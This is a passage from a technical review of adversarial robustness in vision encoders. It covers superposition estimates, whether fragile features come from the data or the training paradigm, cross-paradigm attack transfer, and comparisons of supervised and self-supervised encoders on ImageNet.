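In a real network, nobody knows the full list of features, so researchers estimate superposition indirectly. They usually train a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The activations of a network with more superposition should be harder to reconstruct this way, because there are more features to find and more of them are active at once.

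Gorton and Lewis applied this to ResNet18 classifiers trained on ImageNet. Sparse autoencoders that could use the same number of directions consistently reconstructed activations more accurately in networks with stronger adversarial training. They could think of no explanation other than reduced superposition, but adversarial training might instead make the activations simpler, for example by confining them to fewer dimensions, without reducing the overlap between the features that remain.

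In the last stage of the network, PGD raised the average number of active dictionary directions from 126 to 351, as one would expect if attacks work by nudging many features at once. But the one-step attack raised it only to 128, so not every attack activates many more directions. The dictionary was trained on ordinary images, so it may need more directions to describe unfamiliar activations even without interference.

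Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training can also increase superposition. They calculated each dictionary direction's share $p_i$ of the total activation and then the number of *effective features*,

$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big).$$

$F$ is 100 when 100 directions have equal shares, and much smaller when a few of them dominate. The paper divides $F$ by the number of neurons to measure superposition.

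In small networks, adversarial training reduced the number of effective features by up to 60% with ten classes but increased it up to twofold with two. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the deepest layers gained up to four times as many. The increase disappeared when the network was a quarter as wide. Bereska and colleagues conclude that a network with spare capacity can become robust by adding features, whereas one with little capacity has to drop some.

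This contradicts the simple prediction that robust networks always have less superposition, but it doesn't rule out interference as a cause of adversarial examples. $F$ measures how evenly the activation is spread over the dictionary, not how much the directions overlap. A network could add features in an arrangement that is harder for an attacker to exploit, like the opposite pairs in the toy autoencoder. The count also depends on the settings of the sparse autoencoder, so Bereska and colleagues recommend using it only for comparisons.

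### Encoders trained without class labels

The toy autoencoders had no labels, but the real networks in these attack experiments were mostly classifiers. The toy autoencoders also differ from image encoders because their features are their inputs, so an attacker can change each feature directly. An attacker who changes pixels can exploit interference only if it is easy to shift many irrelevant features slightly through the earlier layers. We can't determine how easy that is from the overlaps in the final layer alone.

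Stevinson and colleagues ran the closest test so far, a preliminary one, on the image encoder of CLIP, which learned from captions. They used sparse autoencoders to describe the encoder's 768-dimensional activations with 49,152 directions. They then took 10,000 images that CLIP classified correctly before an attack and wrongly after it. Replacing the activations in one layer with the sparse autoencoder's reconstruction restored the correct label for at most 11% of the attacked images, so directions learned from ordinary images carry most of the attack's effect. They also compared which directions were active with and without the attack, but treated this as exploratory and did not test whether overlaps between directions caused the errors.

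*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the theory's assumptions hold for DINOv2, but did not attack the encoder. It described each 768-dimensional patch output using eight directions from a dictionary of 32,000, which captured over 88% of the variation. In 768 dimensions, that many directions must have a root-mean-square overlap of at least 0.036, and the learned ones overlapped more than an ideal arrangement would. The same nudges cause more interference when the overlaps are larger. But some of the overlap may come from the method, because it required every direction to be a mixture of real activations.

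Fel and colleagues also found that the representations were partly dense, meaning they did not behave like sums of a few independent features. They propose that DINOv2 represents a concept as a region around typical examples instead of a single direction. If so, the formula for interference is only an approximation for this encoder.

In *Beyond Interpretability*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared SimCLR, a contrastive encoder, with a less entangled version whose outputs cannot be negative, which makes each dimension respond mostly to images of one class. With correct labels, linear probes on the two encoders were equally accurate on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. When 90% of the training labels were wrong, accuracy was 34.4% for SimCLR and 48.1% for the less entangled version, which was also more robust to random noise in the images. But Goodfellow and colleagues and Cemgil and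 colleagues both found that robustness to random noise is a poor guide to robustness to attacks.

A more direct test would be to train the same self-supervised encoder with different numbers of dimensions in every layer, and measure how far a label-free attack moves an image's representation relative to the distances between the representations of ordinary images. If interference is a major cause of adversarial examples, the wider encoders should be harder to attack, unless they use the extra dimensions to store more features.

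## Do the fragile features belong to the data or to the training method?

Ilyas and colleagues argue that non-robust features are real patterns in the data. If so, any network could find them, encoders trained without labels should be able to learn from them, and an attack that overwrites them should often fool networks trained in other ways. Li and colleagues argue instead that non-robust features are shortcuts, each useful to only one training paradigm. In that case, patterns taken from a supervised classifier should be nearly useless to other paradigms, and attacks should rarely transfer between paradigms.

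### Usefulness across paradigms

Li and colleagues compare non-robust features to a backdoor, a mark added to the training images of one class. A classifier learns to rely on the mark because it predicts the label, even though it has nothing to do with what the image shows. Li and colleagues test whether a feature is real by checking whether it helps under many kinds of training, because the features people use, such as edges and textures, should do so.

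They define a feature as a filter $g$ that turns one image into another, for example by keeping only the edges. To measure its usefulness, train an encoder $f_T^{(g)}$ on the filtered images under paradigm $T$, then fit the best linear probe $p$. The usefulness is the probe's accuracy:

$$U(g,T) = \max_p \Pr\big(p(f_T^{(g)}(x)) = y\big).$$

The feature's robustness is the accuracy that remains after the worst permitted change to each image. A feature's cross-paradigm usefulness or robustness is its lowest score under any paradigm. Some paradigms give weaker encoders than others even on ordinary images, so Li and colleagues also divide by $U(T)$, the accuracy after training on unfiltered images. The *cross-paradigm relative usefulness* is then

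$$\min_T \frac{U(g,T)}{U(T)}.$$

The researchers compared supervised training, contrastive learning with SimCLR, masked image modelling with MAE, and diffusion with DDPM, an early diffusion model. They used images from CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. Following the procedure of Ilyas and colleagues, they made two new versions of each dataset. They used an adversarially trained classifier to make the "robust" version. For the "non-robust" version, they used an ordinary classifier and limited the change to each image to a Euclidean length of 0.5.

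The table gives the relative usefulness of each version.

| Images | Features | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked | Diffusion | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Robust | 0.880 | 0.791 | 0.896 | 0.831 | 0.791 |
| CIFAR-10 | Non-robust | 0.914 | 0.433 | 0.307 | 0.512 | 0.307 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Robust | 0.880 | 0.775 | 0.691 | 0.861 | 0.691 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Non-robust | 0.645 | 0.074 | 0.134 | 0.141 | 0.074 |

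(For Tiny-ImageNet, the paper prints 0.672 and 0.134 as the lowest values, which do not match its own rows.)

Li and colleagues contrast the lowest values with scores for supervised training alone, which are 0.854 for robust features and 0.823 for non-robust ones on CIFAR-10, and 0.407 and 0.396 on Tiny-ImageNet. These scores are probably accuracies rather than ratios, since 0.854 matches the 85.4% that Ilyas and colleagues reported for their robust images. The supervised column of the table is a fairer comparison. On CIFAR-10 it leads to the same conclusion, that the two kinds of feature are about equally useful to a supervised network but only the robust ones are also useful to the other paradigms.

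### What the low scores measure

The non-robust images still look like ordinary photographs. On CIFAR-10, each pixel value changes by about two grey levels, which contributes only about a thousandth of the variance in pixel values. A self-supervised encoder trained on these images should therefore learn nearly the same things as one trained on unaltered photographs.

But Li and colleagues also fitted the probes on the altered images, whose labels match the perturbation rather than the visible content. A picture of a truck with a perturbation taken from a cat is labelled "cat". An encoder that represents the truck well but not the perturbation gives the probe no information for predicting that label. A low score therefore shows that the encoder responds weakly to the supervised classifier's patterns, not that its representation is poor. The same encoder might do almost as well as usual with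 a probe fitted on correctly labelled photographs.

The scores are still evidence that encoders trained without labels largely, but not completely, ignore the fragile patterns that supervised classifiers use. The paper's appendix reports an ordinary accuracy of 78.5% for a contrastive encoder on CIFAR-10. If this is the same encoder, a ratio of 0.433 corresponds to an accuracy of about 34%, compared with 10% for guessing. The comparison lacks an untrained encoder, which would show how much of the 34% depends on training.

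An encoder can also miss a pattern that is in the data. SimCLR's image alterations may erase it. MAE hides most of each image, and the noise in diffusion training can obscure a change of two grey levels. Like autoencoders, MAE and diffusion models also gain little from restoring such a faint pattern.

The definition is strict because it takes the lowest score over all paradigms. Suppose a filter keeps only the average colour of each picture. A contrastive encoder trained with strong colour shifts would learn to ignore this colour, so the feature would get a low cross-paradigm score. Yet average colour is a property of the data, and it helps to tell a frog from a ship. A low score means that at least one training method does not use the feature, but the feature may still be real.

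### Fragile patterns from self-supervised encoders

Li and colleagues also extracted fragile patterns from the self-supervised models. For the contrastive encoder, they changed a starting image until the encoder matched it with a different photograph. For the masked and diffusion models, they changed it until the model could restore a different photograph from it. They repeated this with random noise as the starting image. They then trained networks with all four training methods on each set of altered images. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing would score 10%.

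| Source of the patterns | Starting images | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | Photographs | 22.2% | 41.8% | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| Contrastive | Noise | 18.7% | 60.0% | 10.1% | 13.7% |
| Masked | Photographs | 14.1% | 9.3% | 32.8% | 21.8% |
| Masked | Noise | 12.0% | 21.7% | 22.2% | 15.5% |
| Diffusion | Photographs | 12.5% | 9.9% | 18.3% | 39.4% |
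| Diffusion | Noise | 14.1% | 14.1% | 18.1% | 31.1% |

In every row, the paradigm that supplied the patterns learns most from them. Self-supervised training can therefore pick up faint patterns, but not the same ones as supervised training. The masked and diffusion models also learn a little from each other's patterns, perhaps because both are trained to restore damaged images.

The supervised column is hard to explain if fragile patterns belong only to the data. A supervised network benefits from any pattern that predicts the label, yet it reached only 12% to 22% on patterns from the other paradigms. It may have learned to predict the labels of the altered images from by-products of the extraction that do not occur in ordinary photographs.

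The 60.0% accuracy counts against the opposite view. The contrastive encoder learned from pictures that look like noise but did far better than guessing on ordinary test images, so the patterns in the noise must also occur in photographs and vary with the class there. Robinson and colleagues describe non-robust features as "highly likely to be statistical coincidences" of high-dimensional data. If these coincidences occurred only in the training images, they would not help on new ones.

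Together, the results suggest that photographs contain many fragile patterns, as Ilyas and colleagues argue, and that the training method determines which of them a network learns, as Li and colleagues argue.

### Training on the "robust" images

Ilyas and colleagues found that ordinary supervised training on robust images gives a partly robust classifier. Li and colleagues repeated this for all four paradigms and tested the results with AutoAttack, allowing changes of up to 4 levels out of 255. They built two sets of robust images, one using a supervised network and the other a contrastive network, both adversarially trained.

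| Training images | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00% | 0.22% | 2.33% | 3.41% |
| Robust, from a supervised network | 3.52% | 0.23% | 2.73% | 2.54% |
| Robust, from a contrastive network | 2.21% | 1.28% | 1.16% | 1.19% |

No encoder kept more than 4% accuracy, and the robust images made little difference to the self-supervised encoders. Li and colleagues concluded that robust features are not enough to make a network robust, and that the robustness Ilyas and colleagues reported may have come from using too weak an attack. One of their supervised networks scored 15.7% under PGD but only 3.7% under AutoAttack, both with a Euclidean budget of 0.5.

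A later revision of the paper replaced that 3.7% with 18.9%, close to the 21.9% that Ilyas and colleagues had reported for the same budget. The revised score at 4 levels out of 255 is 12.4%. This is a harder test because changing every pixel value by 4 levels gives a Euclidean length of up to 0.87. Without random flips and crops during training, the score fell from 12.4% to 4.3%. The original finding for supervised training therefore largely holds under a stronger attack. The revision did not change the near-zero results for the self-supervised paradigms.

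One would expect those near-zero results even if fragile patterns belong to the data. The procedure for building robust images starts from a randomly chosen image and leaves its faint patterns in place, so the fragile patterns remain but are no longer connected with the label. A supervised network then gains nothing from them. A contrastive encoder does not use labels, so a faint pattern that helps it tell two images apart is still as useful as before.

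A fair test would need images without any patterns that are both fragile and useful for the self-supervised task. The images built with an adversarially trained contrastive network come closer to this, and they raised contrastive accuracy under attack from 0.22% to 1.28%. But the procedure for building them also starts from random photographs and leaves many of the photographs' faint patterns in place.

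### Do attacks carry over between paradigms?

Li and colleagues tested whether attacks transfer in two ways. They first attacked two ResNet-18 encoders, one supervised and one contrastive, by raising either the classification loss or the contrastive loss on each and tracking both losses during the attack. Raising one loss had only a limited effect on the other, which they took as evidence that attacks from different paradigms do not transfer.

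A further experiment suggests that much of this is due to the choice of attack. Li and colleagues attacked the contrastive encoder with several losses and measured how well a classifier built on it still worked:

| What the attack increases | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Nothing (no attack) | 78.5% |
| Contrastive loss, with image alterations and projection head | 70.3% |
| Contrastive loss, without image alterations | 70.2% |
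| Contrastive loss, without projection head | 71.1% |
| Contrastive loss, without either | 59.8% |
| Distance from the original representation | 33.2% |
| Classification loss | 0.8% |

The encoder did not change, so the patterns it had learned cannot explain the large differences. An attack can raise the contrastive loss without moving the picture into another class. Pushing the representation away from its original position does far more damage, also without using labels. Li and colleagues accept that the paradigms are not completely separate.

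Their second test avoids this problem by using the classification loss throughout. They added a linear classifier to each self-supervised encoder and attacked it, then tested the altered images on the other models. They also included three supervised networks with different architectures: ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and Inception-v3. Attacks transferred well among the supervised networks but poorly between paradigms, even between supervised and contrastive networks with the same architecture.

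This is their best evidence on transfer, but it has gaps. The masked encoder was a transformer and the diffusion model used a U-Net, so in these cases the architecture changed along with the paradigm. Only the supervised and contrastive models shared an architecture, and they learned from differently altered images. The experiment also included only one model for each self-supervised paradigm, so it doesn't show whether an attack on one contrastive encoder would fool another. If it would not, the weakness would be specific to each trained network rather than to the paradigm, as one might expect if training simply leaves encoders unconstrained between examples.

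Pulfer and colleagues partly fill this gap. They found that attacks rarely transferred among 18 self-supervised encoders, but did so somewhat more often between encoders trained by the same method. All of the encoders were trained on ImageNet, though the DINOv2 models' training data also included other images. Training on the same photographs is therefore not enough to make attacks transfer, at least when they target the encoder's final output.

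### One perturbation for many tasks

Attacks transfer widely between tasks that use the same encoder. *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2023) introduced AdvEncoder, which computes a single perturbation that works on many images. The attacker has the encoder but doesn't know what images it learned from or what users will build on it. A generator network turns a fixed random vector into a perturbation that changes each pixel value by at most 10 out of 255. The generator is trained to move the representations of altered images away from those of the originals and to change the images' finest details.

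Zhou and colleagues tested ResNet-18 encoders trained with 14 methods, 13 of them self-supervised. In one case, they attacked a SimCLR encoder trained on ImageNet, using CIFAR-10 images to compute the perturbation. The attack succeeded on 71.9% of images for a CIFAR-10 classifier, 55.9% for STL-10 (another set of everyday objects), 64.3% for traffic signs and 71.5% for a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The attack also worked on image search. With a DINO encoder, the search score for traffic signs fell from 88.5 to 30.7 out of 100.

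Other work finds the same across different tasks. In *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025) attacked CLIP and other vision transformers, disrupting classification, captioning, image and text search, segmentation and depth estimation. Çağatan and colleagues found that an encoder's vulnerability on ImageNet strongly predicts its vulnerability when users train linear classifiers on it for other tasks. For MoCo v3, attacks computed separately for each image caused a drop of 54% on ImageNet and 56% on the other tasks.

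These results show that a public encoder is a security risk for everyone who builds on it, but they do not settle whether fragile features belong to the data. All the tasks use the same representation, so an attack that changes it enough is likely to make every task fail. This is true whether the encoder relied on patterns that any network would learn or on a shortcut specific to its own training.

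Zhou and colleagues also tried their perturbations on encoders trained with other methods, and report that the attack transfers effectively. This is evidence about the disagreement, but it covers a narrow range of training methods. Nearly all of them train the encoder by comparing altered views of the same picture, and none trains it to fill in hidden patches or remove noise. Li and colleagues' account allows for transfer between methods this similar. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) has the same limitation, because it studies perturbations that transfer widely among CLIP and its variants.

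### Attacks that do cross between paradigms

The strongest evidence against Li and colleagues comes from Wu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features*. They trained a generator on ImageNet to disrupt the features of a DINO encoder, an MAE encoder, or both. They then used the altered images on supervised classifiers that the generator had never had access to. These are the shares of 1,000 ImageNet photographs on which the attack fooled some of the classifiers:

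| Encoder attacked | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | Inception-v3 | Swin (transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 57.6% | 83.2% | 78.5% | 33.1% |
| MAE | 78.1% | 86.4% | 77.8% | 47.4% |
| Both | 81.7% | 94.8% | 89.7% | 59.8% |

Wu and colleagues also applied the same method to a supervised transformer of the same size. Attacks made on DINO and MAE transferred better to every classifier they tested than attacks made on this transformer did. If attacks transferred mainly within a training paradigm, the supervised transformer should have been the best starting point for fooling other supervised networks.

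The attack's success depended heavily on which part of the encoder it targeted. Transfer tended to improve as Wu and colleagues targeted deeper layers, then dropped at the last one. They got the best results in the layer just before the last, by targeting the vectors that determine how strongly a transformer's patches influence one another. Targeting that layer's whole output worked less well, especially for MAE. The final layer may be the most specialised for the training task, so attacks on an encoder's final output, such as those of Pulfer and colleagues, could understate how much different encoders have in common.

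However, these attacks may not work by overwriting faint patterns. Wu and colleagues allowed changes of up to 10 levels, compared with 4 in Li and colleagues' transfer tests. Wu and colleagues' attack on both encoders also fooled six adversarially trained classifiers on 52.5% to 89.1% of the photographs. Adversarial training should make a classifier rely less on faint patterns, so the generator may have learned to damage coarser textures that most networks use. If so, the results show that different paradigms share some features, but not that they share the fragile ones.

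*Backbone is All You Need* (Musso, Battocchio and colleagues, 2026) measured how often attacks transfer between detectors of AI-generated images. Each detector was a small classifier on top of a frozen encoder, which was either CLIP, DINOv2 or Swin. Swin is a transformer trained with class labels. With changes of up to 8 levels, about 56% of attacks transferred between the CLIP and Swin detectors. Attacks computed on DINOv2 fooled the CLIP detector in 31% of cases and the Swin detector in 28%. Attacks computed on CLIP or Swin fooled the DINOv2 detector in only 8% to 10% of cases.

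Part of this difference comes from how hard each detector is to attack directly. An ordinary PGD attack with full access succeeded every time on CLIP and Swin, but only 62% of the time on DINOv2. Musso and colleagues' own attack, which needs access only to the encoder, succeeded on DINOv2 56% of the time. Relative to that 56%, transfer from DINOv2 to the other two detectors is about as good as transfer between CLIP and Swin. Attacks transferred to the DINOv2 detector still succeed unusually rarely, even allowing for its greater resistance.

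The 56% suggests that training with captions and training with class labels produce some of the same weaknesses, perhaps because captions and labels both describe what a picture shows. But detecting generated images depends on faint traces left by the generator, and a perturbation might hide these traces without exploiting anything the two encoders share. Perturbations could therefore transfer more easily in this task than in object recognition.

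### An experiment that would decide

The experiments so far vary the objective, the architecture, the image alterations and sometimes the attack all at once. A better comparison would train the same transformer on the same photographs under all four paradigms, with the same cropping and colour changes wherever the objective allows, and with several encoders per paradigm started from different random values. Every attack would take the same form and target the same layer, with its strength adjusted to do equal damage to each encoder it was computed on. Random noise of the same size would serve as a control.

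The explanations then make different predictions:

- If networks of every kind learn the same fragile patterns from the data, attacks should transfer about as well between paradigms as within them.
- If each paradigm has its own shortcuts, attacks should transfer well between encoders trained the same way and poorly between the others.
- If encoders are fragile because training leaves them unconstrained, attacks should transfer poorly even between two encoders that differ only in their random starting values.

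Poor transfer between paradigms would not settle whether the patterns are in the data, because two networks can learn the same features but arrange them differently. Researchers could test this by planting two faint patterns in the training photographs, one that depends on the picture's class and one that varies from picture to picture regardless of class. Both patterns would have to survive the cropping, colour changes, masking and noise used in training. The researchers could then invert each pattern in new photographs and measure how far the representation moves.

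Both planted patterns would belong to the data by construction. If supervised encoders responded only to the class pattern while contrastive encoders also responded to the pattern that distinguishes individual pictures, the training objective would determine which patterns in the data make an encoder fragile. If all the encoders responded equally to both patterns, the objective would matter much less than Li and colleagues believe.

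## Are encoders trained without labels more or less vulnerable?

The training objective may affect which fragile patterns an encoder learns, and therefore how easily an attacker can fool a classifier built on it. Two comparisons on ImageNet reached opposite conclusions. Gupta and colleagues found contrastive encoders more vulnerable than supervised ones, while Çağatan and colleagues found self-supervised encoders generally less vulnerable, although both groups tested several of the same methods.

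### What the explanations predict

According to the linear explanation, vulnerability depends on how sharply an encoder's output changes with its input, relative to the distances between ordinary images. This doesn't depend on labels, so there is no reason to expect a consistent difference between encoders trained with and without them. The same is true if encoders are fragile because training leaves them unconstrained between examples. However, methods that match two altered views of a picture might produce slightly more robust encoders than supervised training with weaker alterations, because they constrain the encoder on more kinds of altered image.

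Under the theory of Ilyas and colleagues, self-supervised encoders should be less vulnerable than supervised ones, at least to attacks meant to change a class label. Training without labels does not reward an encoder for learning fragile patterns that predict the class, so a linear probe should have fewer of them to rely on.

The other two explanations suggest instead that at least some encoders trained without labels are more vulnerable than supervised ones. If false negative pairs cause fragility, contrastive encoders should be more vulnerable, but self-distillation methods such as BYOL and DINO should not be. If interference causes it, encoders trained without labels may be more vulnerable in general. Nothing in their training indicates which features a user will need, so they probably store more features in the same number of dimensions.

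### Two comparisons on ImageNet

Gupta and colleagues attacked public encoders with linear classifiers on top. The table gives ImageNet accuracy, with budgets in grey levels out of 255.

| Network | Training | No attack | PGD, 0.25 | AutoAttack, 0.25 | PGD, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Supervised | 76.7% | 28.2% | 16.2% | 0.7% |
| ResNet50 | SimCLR | 69.0% | 10.9% | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| ResNet50 | SwAV | 75.3% | 11.7% | 10.8% | 0.2% |
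| ResNet50 | BYOL | 74.6% | 32.6% | 17.3% | 1.9% |
| ViT-B (transformer) | Supervised | 81.1% | 59.6% | 47.0% | 27.5% |
| ViT-B (transformer) | MoCo v3 | 76.7% | 39.9% | 27.9% | 2.4% |
| ViT-B (transformer) | DINO | 78.0% | 58.0% | 51.5% | 14.1% |

The perturbation budgets are tiny. Saving the picture as an ordinary 8-bit file would erase a change of a quarter of a grey level, so the test measures sensitivity more than vulnerability to a practical attack.

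SimCLR, SwAV and MoCo v3 all do worse than supervised networks of the same design. BYOL and DINO, which have no negative pairs, do slightly better than the supervised networks under AutoAttack, and Gupta and colleagues take this as evidence for the false-negative explanation. But under PGD, DINO does slightly worse than the supervised transformer at a quarter of a level, and at one level it keeps only about half as much accuracy as the supervised transformer.

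Çağatan and colleagues tested seven self-supervised ResNet50 encoders and the standard supervised one. Their set includes Barlow Twins and VICReg, which prevent constant outputs by making the dimensions of the representation carry different information. They used 18 attacks that compute a separate perturbation for each image and 16 universal attacks, which apply one perturbation to every image. These are the average accuracies:

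| Training | No attack | Per-image attacks | Universal attacks | All 34 attacks | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3 | 74.6% | 34.0% | 47.8% | 40.5% | 46% |
| BYOL | 74.6% | 32.9% | 45.8% | 38.9% | 48% |
| VICReg | 71.3% | 33.1% | 41.3% | 37.0% | 48% |
| Barlow Twins | 71.2% | 33.1% | 40.2% | 36.5% | 49% |
| SimCLR | 68.9% | 26.6% | 38.3% | 32.1% | 53% |
| DINO | 75.3% | 27.3% | 41.9% | 34.2% | 55% |
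| Supervised | 76.1% | 31.4% | 38.0% | 34.5% | 55% |
| SwAV | 75.3% | 27.9% | 37.8% | 32.6% | 57% |

They conclude that self-supervised encoders are consistently more robust on ImageNet and that their results contradict those of Gupta and colleagues.

### The measurements mostly agree

The two studies got nearly the same results when they ran the same attack on the same kind of encoder. Under the one-step attack at a quarter of a grey level, SimCLR kept 24.3% accuracy and BYOL 39.4% in both studies. The supervised ResNet50 kept 38.2% in one and 38.8% in the other, and SwAV kept 23.4% and 24.7%, respectively. BYOL was the most accurate in both studies under both the one-step attack and PGD, followed by the supervised network, with SimCLR and SwAV well behind.

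Much of the disagreement comes from which self-supervised encoders each study tested. Gupta and colleagues concentrated on contrastive methods, with SimCLR as the main ResNet50 example, and SimCLR is one of the weakest. Çağatan and colleagues added Barlow Twins, VICReg and ResNet50 versions of MoCo v3 and DINO. Under the same one-step attack, DINO kept only 24.7%, while the other three each kept between 42% and 43%. Their seven self-supervised encoders had no consistent advantage under per-image attacks, where four were more robust than the supervised encoder and three were less robust.

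The supervised encoder places low in the final ranking partly because of the universal attacks, under which it ranks seventh of eight, compared with fifth under per-image attacks. Its position also depends on how damage is measured. It is fifth by accuracy under all 34 attacks but seventh by the share of accuracy lost, because it started from the highest accuracy. SimCLR, for example, ends up 2.4 points below the supervised encoder but loses a slightly smaller share of its accuracy.

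Dividing by the original accuracy is a reasonable correction, and Gupta and colleagues do it too, but it can make a weak encoder look more robust than it is. SimCLR already misclassifies many pictures that the supervised encoder gets right. Those are probably difficult pictures that would be easy to attack, but because SimCLR gets them wrong before the attack, they don't add to its measured drop in accuracy.

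### Weak attacks in the average

The average is also a poor guide to the worst an attacker could do. Two of the per-image attacks Çağatan and colleagues tested reduced every ResNet50 to 0.2% accuracy or less. Another, which changes a single pixel, left the supervised network at 73.3%, less than three points below its accuracy without an attack. The five weakest per-image attacks account for about 60% of the supervised network's per-image average. An encoder can therefore do well on this average by resisting attacks that hardly work on any encoder.

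Even PGD was weaker than it should have been at the smaller budget of a quarter of a grey level. With 40 steps, it left SimCLR at 26.8% accuracy, while a single-step attack left it at 24.3%. PGD's steps were probably too large for the budget. Gupta and colleagues also used 40 steps and reduced SimCLR to 10.9%. The weaker version also makes the encoders look more alike. It gave the supervised network a lead of under 9 points over SimCLR, compared with 17 points in Gupta and colleagues' test.

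ResNet50 encoders can be usefully compared only in a narrow range of attack budgets below one grey level, the smallest change an image file can store. Raising the budget to one grey level leaves too little accuracy to compare. At that budget, PGD reduced all eight encoders to 1.5% accuracy or less.

### Three versions of MoCo

MoCo shows how much encoders can differ within contrastive learning. All three versions push different images apart. MoCo v2 added a multi-layer projection head and stronger image alterations. MoCo v3 dropped the queue of earlier images and added a prediction head like BYOL's. Çağatan and colleagues report these results for ResNet50:

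| Encoder | No attack | Per-image attacks | Universal attacks | Share lost, all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v1 | 60.6% | 20.6% | 13.9% | 71% |
| MoCo v2 | 67.7% | 24.6% | 41.2% | 52% |
| MoCo v3, 100 epochs | 68.9% | 30.7% | 41.4% | 48% |
| MoCo v3, 1,000 epochs | 74.6% | 34.0% | 47.8% | 46% |

Most of the gain from v1 to v2 is in resistance to universal attacks. The gain from v2 to v3 does not seem to depend on longer training, because v3 after 100 epochs has about the same ordinary accuracy as v2 and already does 6 points better under per-image attacks. Çağatan and colleagues attribute the gain from v1 to v2 to the projection head, and the gain from v2 to v3 to the prediction head and larger batches. These are plausible guesses, but each new version changed several things at once.

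Versions of MoCo differ more from each other in vulnerability than the supervised encoder differs from most self-supervised ones. False negative pairs are equally common in ImageNet for every version, so they alone cannot explain these differences. But a projection head might reduce the effect of false negatives, because the loss then acts only indirectly on the layer that the probe uses.

The image alterations used in training matter as well. A BYOL encoder trained without colour changes lost 64% of its accuracy under per-image attacks, compared with 56% for a BYOL encoder trained with the usual alterations and a batch size of 512. (The paper prints 60% for the first encoder, which does not match its own averages.) This fits the idea that matching more varied views constrains the encoder more between training images, though the encoder trained without colour changes was also much less accurate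 before the attacks.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

Across all attacks, DINO lost 55% of its accuracy as a ResNet50, 46% as a small transformer and 42% as the larger ViT-B. MoCo v3 lost more as a transformer than as a ResNet50, with losses of 46% as a ResNet50, 61% as the small transformer and 51% as ViT-B. The ranking of methods on one architecture is therefore weak evidence of their ranking on another.

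Much of MoCo's apparent problem with transformers comes from the universal attacks. Under per-image attacks, MoCo v3's accuracy fell by 54% both as a ResNet50 and as a ViT-B. Some of the universal attacks may not have worked properly on transformers. One left every transformer at exactly 0.10% accuracy, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes, but left the ResNet50 versions of DINO and MoCo v3 above 67%. Three others barely changed the accuracy of the DINO and MoCo v3 transformers.

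Çağatan and colleagues did not test a supervised transformer, so their claim about supervised and self-supervised training is based on ResNet50. Gupta and colleagues found that the supervised ViT-B was the most robust transformer in every test except AutoAttack. They used public networks with different training recipes, so that advantage could come from the labels or from some other part of the training.

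### When the training is the same

Studies that train the encoders themselves can avoid this problem, and they have mostly found contrastive learning less robust. In Gupta and colleagues' matched experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the self-supervised encoder was the least robust. *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi, 2023) found the same on both datasets, using 20-step PGD with several limits on perturbation size. Adding a supervised loss to the contrastive one made the encoder more robust.

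The ranking changed when Ghofrani and colleagues trained the networks adversarially. Contrastive training on attacked images, followed by adversarial fine-tuning of the whole network with labels, gave the best accuracy and robustness of the combinations they tried. Contrastive learning can therefore still be a useful first stage of robust training, even though ordinary contrastive encoders are vulnerable.

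Gupta and colleagues also tested video classifiers, all with the same 18-layer design. On UCF101, a set of human-action clips, a supervised network had 59.4% accuracy and a contrastive one called CVRL had 60.2%. AutoAttack with a budget of one level reduced the supervised network's accuracy to 12.6% and CVRL's to 3.7%. The two networks started out almost equally accurate, so CVRL's loss was larger in both absolute and relative terms.

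These results are good evidence against the contrastive methods tested. They do not cover ResNet50 versions of MoCo v3, BYOL, VICReg or Barlow Twins, the four encoders that did best in Çağatan and colleagues' comparison, so both sets of results can be right.

### Resistant features, poorly separated classes

In *Adversarial Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning Features*, Mehlman and Narayanan (2025) found that contrastive features resist perturbation better than supervised ones but separate the classes less well, which limits how much they help a classifier. This may reconcile the conflicting findings on whether encoders trained without labels are more vulnerable.

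An attack changes a prediction when it moves an image's representation across a class border. Suppose an attack moves a supervised encoder's representation by 1.0 towards a border that is 0.8 away, and the same attack moves a contrastive encoder's representation by only 0.6 towards a border that is 0.4 away. Both classifiers make a mistake, even though the contrastive encoder's representation moves less.

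This can explain why an encoder looks robust when one measures how far its features move and fragile when one measures accuracy. It could reconcile Mehlman and Narayanan's finding about features with Gupta and colleagues' finding about classifiers. It doesn't explain why Gupta and colleagues' finding differs from Çağatan and colleagues' finding, because both groups measured the accuracy of classifiers.

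Other evidence that self-supervised encoders have more stable features is mixed. SSP, one of the universal attacks that Çağatan and colleagues tested, uses no labels and is designed only to distort a network's internal features. Under this attack, accuracy fell to 9.4% for the supervised ResNet50 but stayed between 23.3% and 48.6% for the self-supervised ones. But another label-free attack, aimed at the final layers, left every ResNet50 below 5% accuracy. In Petrov and Kwiatkowska's label-free tests, the supervised encoder fell within the range of the self-supervised ones on most measures.

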